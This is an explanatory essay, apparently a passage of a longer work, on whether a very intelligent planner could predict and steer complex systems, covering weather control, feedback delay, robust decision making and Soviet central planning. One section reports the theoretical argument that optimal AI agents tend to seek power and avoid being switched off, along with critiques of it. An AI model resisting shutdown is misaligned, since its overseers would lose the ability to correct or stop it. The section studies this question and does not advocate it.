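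Controlling more realistic storms takes much more energy. Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, simulated two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki and Andrew. They calculated the smallest change to the atmosphere that would reduce wind damage about six hours later. In one experiment, changing the temperature in and around Iniki reduced its winds to near or below the level that causes damage, but only at the sixth hour, after which the strong winds returned. The researchers called the energy required "enormous". It fell by more than half when they halved the model's grid spacing, so they hoped more detailed models would find interventions that needed less energy. To supply the energy, they suggested solar power stations in space that would heat chosen parts of the atmosphere with microwaves.

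They also noted that a small push works only if it comes early, but the earlier it comes, the less reliably anyone can predict its effect. They suggested making repeated corrections, or changing the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane, which can be predicted further ahead than the storm's internal motions.

Their experiments avoided much of this dilemma by treating the simulation as reality, so the controller had an exact forecast of what would happen without a push. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025), the controller instead had to estimate the state of a simulated cyclone from imperfect observations. Every hour, it used 100 one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. Removing it from areas about 250 kilometres from the centre weakened the storm. At any one time, these areas could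 cover less than 1,000 square kilometres in total.

The controller had far better observations than any weather service. Every hour it received wind, temperature and humidity readings from points 10 kilometres apart throughout the storm, with wind errors of only about 0.1 metres per second. The interventions were strong, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%, and their location had to keep changing. The method failed when the researchers restricted it to the smallest areas. They did not measure how often it would succeed across many storms.

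Feedback can at least make better use of limited force. In simulations described in *Would artificially cooling the ocean ahead of a land-destined tropical cyclone*, cooling 260,000 square kilometres of sea ahead of a hurricane weakened it by only 15%. University of Miami's *Artificial ocean cooling to weaken hurricanes is futile, study finds* (2022) puts the energy required at more than 100 times what the United States used in 2019. That seems much too high, since cooling the top 100 metres of that area by 2°C would mean removing heat equal to only about twice that year's US energy consumption. Even so, no country could remove that much heat in time for a storm.

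*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) is more optimistic. It proposes redirecting the weather with small, well-timed pushes, and reports that in simple models the pushes contained less than 2% of the system's energy. In Aurora, an AI weather model, pushes applied several days ahead moved a hurricane's track away from a major city. The Aurora result is weak evidence about small pushes in the real atmosphere, because AI weather models seem to misrepresent how small disturbances grow.

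Even a successful push would eventually change the weather elsewhere in ways nobody could predict, and after a few weeks no forecaster could say whether those changes had done more good than harm. Hoffman and his colleagues point out that a hurricane that threatens New Orleans may also bring rain that farmers in the Midwest need. The controller could keep making corrections, but someone would have to decide whose weather mattered most.

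### What delay does

Feedback replaces one long forecast with many short ones, but each must cover the delay between an event and the effect of the correction. Suppose again that a is 1.5 and disturbances are never larger than 1, and that the controller now measures perfectly. If it can respond at once, the error never exceeds 1. If its measurements arrive five steps late, the disturbances it has not yet seen can add up to

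1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴ + 1.5⁵ ≈ 20.8.

More intelligence cannot reduce this error if the disturbances are random. Faster measurement can.

Delay can cause trouble even when errors would not grow by themselves. Suppose a shock raises inflation two percentage points above a central bank's target, where it will stay unless the bank acts. Each quarter, the bank changes interest rates by enough to remove the whole gap it sees. The table shows the gap in percentage points if a rate change takes one, two or three quarters to affect inflation.

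| Quarter | No extra delay | One quarter's delay | Two quarters' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | −2 | 6 |

With a delay, the bank keeps correcting a gap that its earlier decisions are already closing. If the delay is two quarters, these corrections make inflation less and less stable. The bank could avoid this by correcting only 25% of the gap each time. Even with the same delay, the gap would then fall to about 0.1 points by the sixth quarter and stay small. The bank could also allow for the effects of earlier decisions that have not yet appeared, but it would need a reliable model to do so.

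Real central banks face longer delays, because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on inflation. They therefore have to act on forecasts, which are of little use more than a year ahead. They cope partly by changing rates gradually and partly by persuading people that inflation will return to the target. People who believe this are less likely to raise wages and prices in response to a temporary shock, which makes the economy more stable.

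Gradual correction is harder in an epidemic because infections multiply. Suppose they double every three days and the reported figures are twelve days old. When the government sees 1,000 new infections a day, the true number is 16,000. If it then imposes restrictions that stop the growth immediately, the reported figures will still rise for twelve days, and ministers may wrongly conclude that the restrictions have failed. Quicker testing would help more than a better forecast of the following year.

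A planner can pursue a distant goal with short forecasts if it can keep correcting its course, so it does not always have to foresee events past the forecast horizon. It does need a longer forecast when its corrections take longer to work than it can see ahead, or when it has to make an irreversible decision.

### Other ways in which control fails

A controller needs a usable model, though not a perfect one. With a = 1.5, a push of −1.5x would bring the error to zero if it had exactly the intended effect. If the push is twice as strong as intended, the next error is 1.5x − 3x = −1.5x. The error has changed sign but grown as much as it would have without control. A controller that adjusts to measured results can learn to push less, if the early errors don't make it fail first.

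A feedback controller also needs enough different responses. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby stated this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of possible states or actions. Suppose any of 12 faults can strike a machine, and each response leads to a different result for each fault. An operator with only one response gets 12 possible results. With four responses, she can reduce them to three at best, and she needs 12 responses to get the same result every time. In general, a controller with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of results below D/R.

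Someone balancing a broomstick who can move her hand only left and right cannot stop it from falling forwards, however closely she watches it. A central bank with one interest rate cannot cool a booming region and stimulate a depressed one at the same time. A more intelligent planner might invent responses that people had not thought of. It can also choose a goal that needs less control. For example, a government can get people to pay their taxes without controlling what they cook for dinner.

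Opponents can defeat a controller that would otherwise succeed. Unlike the weather, a rival government can deliberately undo a correction. It can answer a tariff with its own, or hide its troops so that the controller responds to a threat that isn't there. Opponents can also randomise their actions, which limits how well even a very intelligent controller can anticipate them. If the two sides push equally hard in opposite directions, their efforts cancel out and disturbances grow as though neither side were in control. The planner then has to push harder, act sooner than its rival, or offer the rival a reason to stop pushing.

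## Which strategies work without a forecast?

Feedback control does little for planners whose decisions are irreversible or whose corrections would come too late. A town that builds a reservoir is stuck with its size for decades, and nobody can predict how much rain will fall in that time. Its planners can still choose sensibly if they find a plan that works across a wide range of rainfall. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued similarly that people with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it to solve problems, not to foresee the unforeseeable, and that it would come up with "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". It is unclear how many goals such plans can reach.

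### Predicting the result but not the route

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to predict either player's moves. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for both players. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where they started.

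Chess ratings put a number on such expectations. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The formula gives an expected score of about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and about 0.91 for a lead of 400, without using any information about the moves.

Yudkowsky can predict that a friend will get him to the airport only if he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* adds that a pinball machine has no equivalent of the friend's wish. Someone who knows the odds of each bounce knows all that can be known about where the ball will end up. Kasparov's skill, by contrast, helps to predict the result of a chess game only if he is trying to win. If someone had paid him to lose, the same skill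 would make a loss more likely.

Outside games, the condition about fit with the environment is the hardest to check. If Kasparov played roulette, his goal would be obvious and he would be as intelligent as ever, but he would probably lose money, because nothing he can do affects where the ball lands. The drive to the airport is different because many routes lead there and a wrong turn adds only a few minutes. If the only road crossed a bridge that had just collapsed, a better driver would be no more likely to arrive. So we can reasonably predict success without predicting the steps when many routes lead to the goal and later actions can make up for earlier mistakes.

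Predicting success also requires evidence of skill at the task itself. Kasparov's rating came from hundreds of chess games. A new superintelligence would have no comparable record in politics, so anyone who predicted its success there would have to argue from its performance at other things.

### Choosing for many futures

A planner who cannot tell which future will occur can look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in many possible futures. The best-known method for finding one is robust decision making, which researchers developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and on Eastern Europe's move to market economies. In both cases, analysts could not agree on how the system worked, how likely the outcomes were or how to value them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert,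 Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this deep uncertainty.

1. The planners list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they do not control, the measures of success and the ways in which all of these might be related.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one strategy with one possible future.
3. For each future, the computer compares every strategy with the one that would have done best there.
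4. The planners pick a promising strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails.
5. The planners change the strategy to deal with those failures, and the search begins again.

The comparison in the third step uses a quantity called regret:

regret = result of the best strategy for that future − result of the chosen strategy.

Suppose a town has three ways to secure its water supply. The table gives invented net benefits in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

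| Strategy | Wet future | Normal future | Dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the river | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 10 (65) | 65 |
| Recycle waste water | 85 (15) | 80 (10) | 60 (15) | 15 |
| Build a desalination plant | 50 (50) | 55 (35) | 75 (0) | 50 |

If the town's best guess is normal rainfall and it plans only for that, it will rely on the river. If it wants to minimize its maximum regret, it will recycle, even though recycling is not the best strategy in any of the three futures.

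The town may still be able to make some use of probabilities. If we leave out the wet future, recycling has the higher average benefit whenever the chance of a dry future is above one in six. The councillors don't need to agree on whether that chance is 30% or 60%, because both figures favour recycling.

The statistician Leonard Savage studied the rule of minimising the largest regret around 1950 and described its faults. It can give too much weight to a very unlikely disaster or windfall. Adding an option that nobody should take can also change which strategy the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a hydroelectric dam that would bring in 200 in the wet future and lose 20 in the other two. The largest regret is now 115 for recycling and 100 for relying on the river, so the rule switches to the river, although the payoffs of both strategies are unchanged. Lempert and colleagues therefore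 use regret to find the futures in which a strategy fails, and leave people to judge how much those futures matter.

In 2010 Lempert and David Groves published an analysis of this kind for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves part of southern California. The agency's water plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. Letting managers add measures when they saw shortages coming removed about 70% of the high-cost outcomes, and also starting some storage and recycling projects earlier raised that to more than 80%. RAND has also applied the method to defence. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested plans for choosing a mix of munitions and found one that was robust over a wide range of futures.

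The 2003 study sought a policy for the world's economy and environment over the whole century. No fixed strategy, from staying on the present course to a crash effort, proved robust. The most successful plans had built-in ways to adjust. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes one for climate policy, a "safety valve" that makes sure emissions fall but limits the cost. Even this strategy did badly in some futures. All of these results come from simulations, so they are evidence that a plan can cope with the futures the analysts included, but not that it has worked over decades in practice.

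With an adaptive plan, planners also use feedback, but they prepare the corrections in advance. The town could recycle water and buy land for a desalination plant now, then build the plant only if the river stays low for two summers in a row. Some US Army planners have used a similar approach called assumption-based planning. They look for actions that make a good future more likely, precautions against a bad one, and warning signs that the plan needs to change.

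### The value of keeping options open

The town's land purchase is worth something even if it never builds the plant. Suppose a company can build a factory for £100 million. The factory will earn £180 million if demand turns out high and £40 million if it turns out low, and the two are equally likely. Building now gives an average profit of

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 40 − 100 = £10 million.

The company could instead pay £5 million to reserve the site for a year, find out what demand is like and build only if it is high. The average profit is then

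0.5 × (180 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = £35 million.

The reservation lets the company wait for the answer before committing itself, but it doesn't improve the company's forecast. It is more valuable when uncertainty is greater. If the factory might earn £220 million or nothing, building now gives an average profit of £10 million, while waiting gives £55 million. However, the company gains only if it learns something during the year. If demand is still a coin toss at the end, it has wasted £5 million. It may also lose the market to a rival while it waits.

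Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects this to an old result in decision theory: free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The result does not cover situations where other people react. A player can sometimes gain by giving up an option in view of a rival, like the army that burns its bridge. Lempert and colleagues add that some officials call a plan flexible because they want to leave a hard choice to somebody else.

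### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result about options. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent must stay forever. The right door leads to a choice between rooms B and C. Someone who doesn't know what the agent wants can list all six possible rankings of the rooms. Room A comes first in two of them, and B or C comes first in the other four, so the right door is the better choice for twice as many rankings. With 999 rooms behind the right door, it would be the better choice for 99.9% of the rankings.

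Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible goals. If the value of each room is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among n rooms can expect n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one room, 2/3 for two and 0.9 for nine. A switched-off agent resembles the agent in room A, because it can no longer go anywhere else. They conclude that, for most goals, an optimal agent would avoid being switched off.

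The proof requires a finite number of states and an agent that plans perfectly and always knows which state it is in. The options behind one door must include a matching copy of those behind the other. The version that applies most widely assumes the agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that later work extended the results to some imperfect agents and to agents that learn their own goals. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals, and acknowledge that they do not yet understand when a power-seeking agent would disempower others.

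Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting goals in this way reveals little about what a real agent will do, because an agent pursues the goal it has, and its designers did not pick that goal at random. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave. It might count sheep in a different way in each state. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. But if a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as equivalent, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the argument about being switched off. Thorstad adds that an agent will not necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank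 to get it.

Tarsney accepts that power is useful for many goals, but shows that people often cannot say which of two positions gives an agent more of it. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, while an agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the second. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so we often cannot use the argument to predict what an agent will do. Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with that much power.

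A planner is usually uncertain about what the world will be like, not about its own goal. The same counting argument applies if each possible future would make a different position best, because a planner that can still move to many positions is more likely to be able to reach the right one. But some futures are likelier than others, just as some goals are. Options can also duplicate one another, so having more of them doesn't always make a planner more adaptable.

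### Making the world easier to predict

A planner can also change its surroundings so that it has less to predict. A chess player who is ahead often exchanges pieces, because a simpler position gives the opponent fewer chances to surprise them. A grower with a heated greenhouse no longer needs to know the date of the last frost. A port that handles only standard containers can plan its cranes and ships without knowing what is inside each one. The greenhouse and the container standard both cost money to set up.

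In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a general reason for such choices. He shows that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires tends to make choices that leave less to chance. If it can have A, B or a coin toss between them, the toss is never better than the better of A and B. The agent also tends to make choices that give it more choices later, and the two tendencies can conflict, since a life with many decisions ahead is harder to predict. Gallow shows only that the agent is more likely to make such choices than if it picked at random, so the effect may be small.

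States have often made the people and land they govern easier to predict. The political scientist James Scott called this legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps showing who owned each field, so that a distant tax office could estimate what a village would pay. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters in the late eighteenth century began replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, so that they could calculate how much timber a forest would yield. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second often grew much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil healthy.

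The foresters made timber easier to predict for one generation by removing things they did not measure. A planner that simplifies its surroundings therefore has to know which details it can safely remove. A greenhouse is a safer simplification because the grower can see within a season whether the crop is failing, while a forester may have to wait 80 years.

### The price of robustness

In the town's table, recycling costs £10 million more than relying on the river if rainfall is normal. That is cheap insurance for a town, but a similar sacrifice can lose a contest that only the best competitor wins. Suppose ten companies compete for a market. Nine choose a robust design that scores 70 in every future, and the tenth chooses one that scores 100 in one future out of five and 20 in the rest. The tenth wins 20% of the time, while each of the others wins about 9%. Lempert and colleagues accept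 that robustness does not suit everyone. Entrepreneurs seeking a fortune, or leaders who want to overturn the established order, may care most about the few futures in which they could win big.

For some goals, no strategy works in most futures. A record company can reliably make money by releasing many songs and promoting the ones that catch on. But the differing charts in the Music Lab experiment suggest that no plan can reliably make one particular song by an unknown band the most popular of the year. A planner can often avoid this problem by choosing a broader goal, provided it would accept any outcome that meets that goal.

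A table of futures also does not help against a future that nobody thought to include. In 1893 an American press association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly expected businesses to communicate by electric transmissions, and another wrongly expected three hours to be a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which commentators to believe, so Lempert and colleagues use the example to argue for large and varied sets of futures. They warn that their method is most likely to go wrong when the set is too narrow, and advise analysts to include doubtful futures rather than risk omitting an important one. Reserves of money, food or spare capacity give some protection even against events that nobody listed, but planners who do not know what they are preparing for cannot know how much to hold.

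A planner's opponents can also keep reserves, build barriers and leave their options open. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that much less intelligent people could cancel out a planner's intervention if they observed the situation more often and responded faster. For example, a clever change to a town's politics might not last long if the residents noticed its effects every day and the planner checked only once a year. In the commenter's view, the planner would have to leave behind something that could keep correcting events on its behalf. In the town, that might be a loyal local organisation.

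## What does the record of central economic planning show?

From 1928 until the late 1980s, the Soviet government tried to direct a whole economy from Moscow. It owned nearly all the factories, so it had far more control than most planners, but it still depended on millions of people to report accurately and carry out instructions. Economists were arguing about whether such a system could work even before the Soviet one existed. Some later concluded that the Soviet system mainly lacked computing power, so its record is a useful test of how much better calculation helps a planner.

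### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not work out the cheapest way to produce things. One of his examples is deciding whether to generate electricity from a river or extend a coal mine. In a market economy, an investor can add up the prices of the cement, machinery and labour for each project. Those prices reflect what other people would pay to use the same things elsewhere. A socialist state owns all the machinery and never buys or sells it, so the machinery has no such price. Mises accepted that people could still trade their rations, such as one cigar for five cigarettes, and that planners could learn from these trades what consumers wanted. But the trades would not show planners whether cement is more useful in a dam or a mine.

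The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that officials could find the right prices by trial and error. They would start with any set of prices, then raise the prices of goods in short supply and lower the prices of surplus goods. In 1967 Lange wrote that a computer made this trial and error unnecessary, because it could solve the equations for the right prices "in less than a second". He regarded the market as an old and slow computer that often overshoots, as in the business cycle. But he conceded that some economic problems might be too large for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against what people bought.

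Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that solving the equations was a smaller problem for planners than getting the numbers to put into them, because nobody has them all. A shipping agent may earn a living by knowing which ships have empty space this week. Official statistics lump such ships together with others that differ in location and quality, and the space may be gone before anyone compiles the figures. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. For example, a machinist may hear that a lathe needs attention without being able to explain how they can tell.

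Hayek's best-known example is a shortage of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, although most never learn why it became scarce. Like the one-bit controller in the section on feedback, they can respond well to very little information. Hayek added that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a central office could collect the facts once and take as long as it needed to make the plan.

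*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes two histories of the socialist calculation debate. In the older one, Lange won by showing that planners could reach the same balance of supply and demand as a perfect market. In the newer one, he missed the point because he asked where an economy would settle if tastes and technologies stopped changing, while Mises and Hayek were asking how it adjusts when they change.

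### Balancing steel and coal

Soviet planners drew up a balance for each important material, rather than setting prices by Lange's method or solving his equations. Each balance compared the supply from production, stocks and imports with what everyone needed. This was difficult because industries use one another's products.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. A tonne of steel takes two tonnes of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, for pit props and tools. The government wants 80 tonnes of steel for machinery and 200 tonnes of coal for heating. Total output must then satisfy

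steel = 80 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 200 + 2 × steel.

The planners can solve this by repeated correction. They start with the 80 and 200 tonnes they want, add the steel and coal needed to produce those amounts, and then recalculate the steel and coal needed for the new totals.

| Round | Steel (tonnes) | Coal (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 360 |
| 2 | 116 | 400 |
| 3 | 120 | 432 |
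| 4 | 123.2 | 440 |
| 5 | 124 | 446.4 |
| Exact answer | 125 | 450 |

If the planners stop after the first round, the plan cannot work. Producing 360 tonnes of coal takes 36 tonnes of steel, which leaves 64 for machinery instead of 80. Producing 100 tonnes of steel takes 200 tonnes of coal, which leaves 160 for heating instead of 200.

The calculation is easy with two goods, but with hundreds, each correction upsets many other balances, and Soviet officials worked by hand. The blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls the result "kind of a trainwreck". The economy made millions of products, but the first Soviet table of which industries supplied which, built in 1960, covered only 157, according to Cottrell and Cockshott.

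Even a correct plan needs revising when something goes wrong. Suppose the mines produce 405 tonnes of coal, 10% less than planned, and the government insists on its 80 tonnes of steel for machinery. The steelworks need 241 tonnes of coal, leaving only 164 for heating, a cut of 18%. Soviet governments usually protected heavy industry and defence in this way, so households bore most of the shortages.

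### How officials ran the economy

Historians learned much more about Soviet planning after the archives opened in the early 1990s. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) describes how the government supplied industry with materials in the 1930s. The Politburo, the small group of party leaders around Stalin, set the investment budget and a few broad totals, such as the output of heavy industry. The state planning commission, Gosplan, had about 700 specialists to work out the rest. The ministry of heavy industry needed 13 phases of work to prepare its plan for 1934 and 19 for 1939. Ministries bargained over their targets and tried to keep them vague. The government never formally approved the ministries' main production targets, so the ministries worked from drafts.

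According to Markevich and Gregory, earlier research had established that the Soviet five-year plans had little effect on operations. Managers paid more attention to quarterly plans, but those did not last either. *The Wheels of A Command Economy*, a study of how the state allocated vehicles, found that political decrees overturned the quarterly plans and that wholesalers kept vehicles for themselves or sent them to other customers. In 1980 the economist Eugène Zaleski concluded that the Soviet economy was not really planned, because officials allocated resources case by case after adopting the plan.

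In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of the archival research, Gregory and Harrison (2005) agree that officials "made it up as they went along", relying on intuition, precedent and common sense. Stalin wanted to delegate, but his subordinates knew that a superior could reverse any decision, so they passed even trivial questions upwards. As a result, he had to make far more decisions than he wanted to.

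The Soviet economy used feedback, but most of it came from managers appealing to their superiors. Customers had little influence, since a factory could meet its target with shoes that nobody wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) puts it, a manager judged on quantity does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. Managers also had reason to understate what their factories could make and overstate the materials they needed. The government usually rescued enterprises that ran out of money, so they had little reason to economise.

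Changing the people in charge did not remove these incentives. Gregory and Harrison describe how Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the party's campaign against disloyal managers, then became minister of heavy industry and defended them.

### Fast growth and slow growth

Soviet planning achieved some of its main aims. Steel production rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940. But planning also caused enormous suffering. Gregory and Harrison note that Ukraine's party leader, unlike other regional leaders, did not press for lower grain collections, and millions of people there starved in the famine of 1932–33.

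By Western estimates, Soviet output per worker grew by about 6% a year in the 1950s, 3% in the 1960s, 2% in the 1970s and 1% in the 1980s. Even the government may not have known how bad the slowdown was. For the early 1980s, official statistics showed the economy growing by about 3.5% a year, while the CIA estimated less than 2% and the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin less than 1%.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for the country's investment in equipment and education. They attributed the slowdown to falling returns on investment, meaning that each additional machine added less to output than the one before. This explanation is uncertain because, according to the blog Nintil, Brendan Beare later found statistical mistakes in their data.

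Economists who measured how badly Soviet planners divided resources among industries found modest losses. According to Nintil, the highest estimate was 10% of output. Such studies would tend to miss waste such as unwanted shoes, because these still counted as output. They also provide little evidence about how well an economy develops new products. The early planners could copy steelworks and power stations that already existed abroad, and bring in workers from farms. Later growth depended more on inventions that nobody could specify in advance, which may be why the same system did much worse.

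### OGAS and Cybersyn

Some Soviet scientists hoped that computers would fix the problems of central planning. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, began designing a national computer network later known as OGAS. He wanted a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in workplaces, so that planners could see production data as it came in. The finance ministry and the statistical office fought over control of the network. In 1970 the Politburo refused to build it in full and let ministries develop their own separate systems, so nobody found out whether the full network would have improved planning.

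Chile's Cybersyn project was smaller and got further. In 1971 the socialist government of Salvador Allende brought in the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run newly nationalised industries. Factories sent daily figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer program looked for unusual changes. A factory had a set time to solve a problem before the system alerted officials higher up. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find shortages and direct the trucks still running. The coup of September 1973 removed Allende and ended the project. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents Cybersyn as an attempt to put Lange's idea into practice.

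Cybersyn, however, was closer to feedback control, because it was designed to detect problems quickly and leave most corrections to the factories. Its success during the strike is weak evidence for computer planning, since officials mainly needed the telex messages. Politics ended both projects, so neither shows whether a computer could have run an economy.

### How hard is it to compute the best plan?

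The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to compute an optimal plan for the whole Soviet economy. He considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented after a plywood company asked him how to divide work among its machines. The planner gives every product a value, lists the available resources and the ways of using them, and looks for the combination of products with the highest total value. With n quantities to choose and m constraints, the best general guarantee Shalizi cites is that the number of steps grows in proportion to

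(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If n and m grow together, this is roughly n^3.5.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. Good software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which turns one second into roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the permitted error affects the calculation time only through its logarithm.

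Cottrell and Cockshott, who support planning, made a much more encouraging estimate. They considered an economy with 10 million products and a mid-1980s computer that carried out 200 million instructions a second. A standard exact method would take about 1.5 million years to calculate how much of each product the economy must make to supply a given list of final goods. Twenty rounds of correction, like those in the steel and coal table, would take about three years. But most products need only a few of the others as direct inputs. If each needs 100 on average, the computer can ignore the rest and finish the twenty rounds in 17 minutes.

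When readers cited Cockshott's work in reply to him, Shalizi (2012) answered in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that it solved an easier problem. Cockshott's method assumes that planners have already decided how much of every final product they want and have chosen one way of making each. In the steel and coal example, it doesn't consider whether the steelworks should burn gas instead. Shalizi's planner has to make all those choices together, and adding up the inputs for one plan is at best one step in that search.

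Shalizi is right about the difference, but planners may not need to find the optimum, and markets don't find it either. Cottrell and Cockshott propose letting shops adjust the prices of consumer goods until the goods sell out. Planners would then make more of the goods whose prices rose above the cost of the labour in them, so the plan would improve from one period to the next. Shalizi's figure of a thousand years also depends on the algorithm. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37. This would cut the figure to about five months, though the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

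Fixed costs and indivisible units also make the calculation harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and planners cannot order half a flight. Shalizi points out that no general method handles such fixed costs quickly. He concludes that planning of this kind works when the problem is small enough, the data are good and the goal is clear, and that the size of problem it can handle will keep growing with computing power.

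### War economies and large firms

Governments have planned successfully on a very large scale in wartime. The United States made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. At first, officials gave urgent orders a priority rating, but so many orders received the top rating that it became almost meaningless. In 1943 they began giving the army, the navy and other agencies fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among their contractors. In 1942 the Soviet Union made more tanks and aircraft than Germany, with much less steel.

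These governments needed large numbers of a few known products, and their citizens accepted shortages of nearly everything else. American officials also relied on private, profit-making companies that already knew how to manufacture. In 1919 the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath and others proposed peacetime planning based on the experience of the First World War. Even Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning, agree with Mises and Hayek that those proposals had serious problems.

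Large companies are better evidence that planning can work in peacetime. A supermarket chain, for example, divides stock among its shops without holding an auction. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the Earth through a telescope that shows organisations in green and market transactions in red. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines, because most people work inside organisations, where managers tell them what to do.

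But the chain buys its apples at market prices and soon finds out whether customers want them. Shalizi argues that firms can plan partly because profit gives them a clear, narrow goal. Hayek noted that even a highly mechanised factory depends on being able to buy roof tiles and stationery at short notice. Large firms therefore show that central planning can work within a market economy, but they are weaker evidence that it could replace one.

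### What more intelligence would change

The Soviet system had several weaknesses, so its failure does not show how a much more intelligent planner would do. Some were failures of calculation, but others would remain however well the planner could calculate.

| Cause of failure | Would more intelligence remove it? |
|---|---|
| Too much to calculate | Largely, especially if a good plan is enough |
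| No prices for machinery and materials | Partly, by calculating values from accurate data and agreed goals |
| False reports | Partly, by checking reports against other evidence |
| Poor incentives | Partly, if those in power accept better rules |
| Political conflict | Only slightly |
| Unforeseeable change | Only slightly, though the planner could respond faster |

AI could weaken Hayek's argument about local knowledge. He objected that planners would have to rely on statistics, which leave out the details that matter. A system that could read millions of messages could keep those details, such as a shipping agent's report that one ship had room. It could also learn some tacit knowledge from sensors, such as a microphone recording the sound of a lathe. But the agent might not report the spare room if he gained nothing by sharing it, and a manager who knew that the system used his reports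 to set his target would still have a reason to lie.

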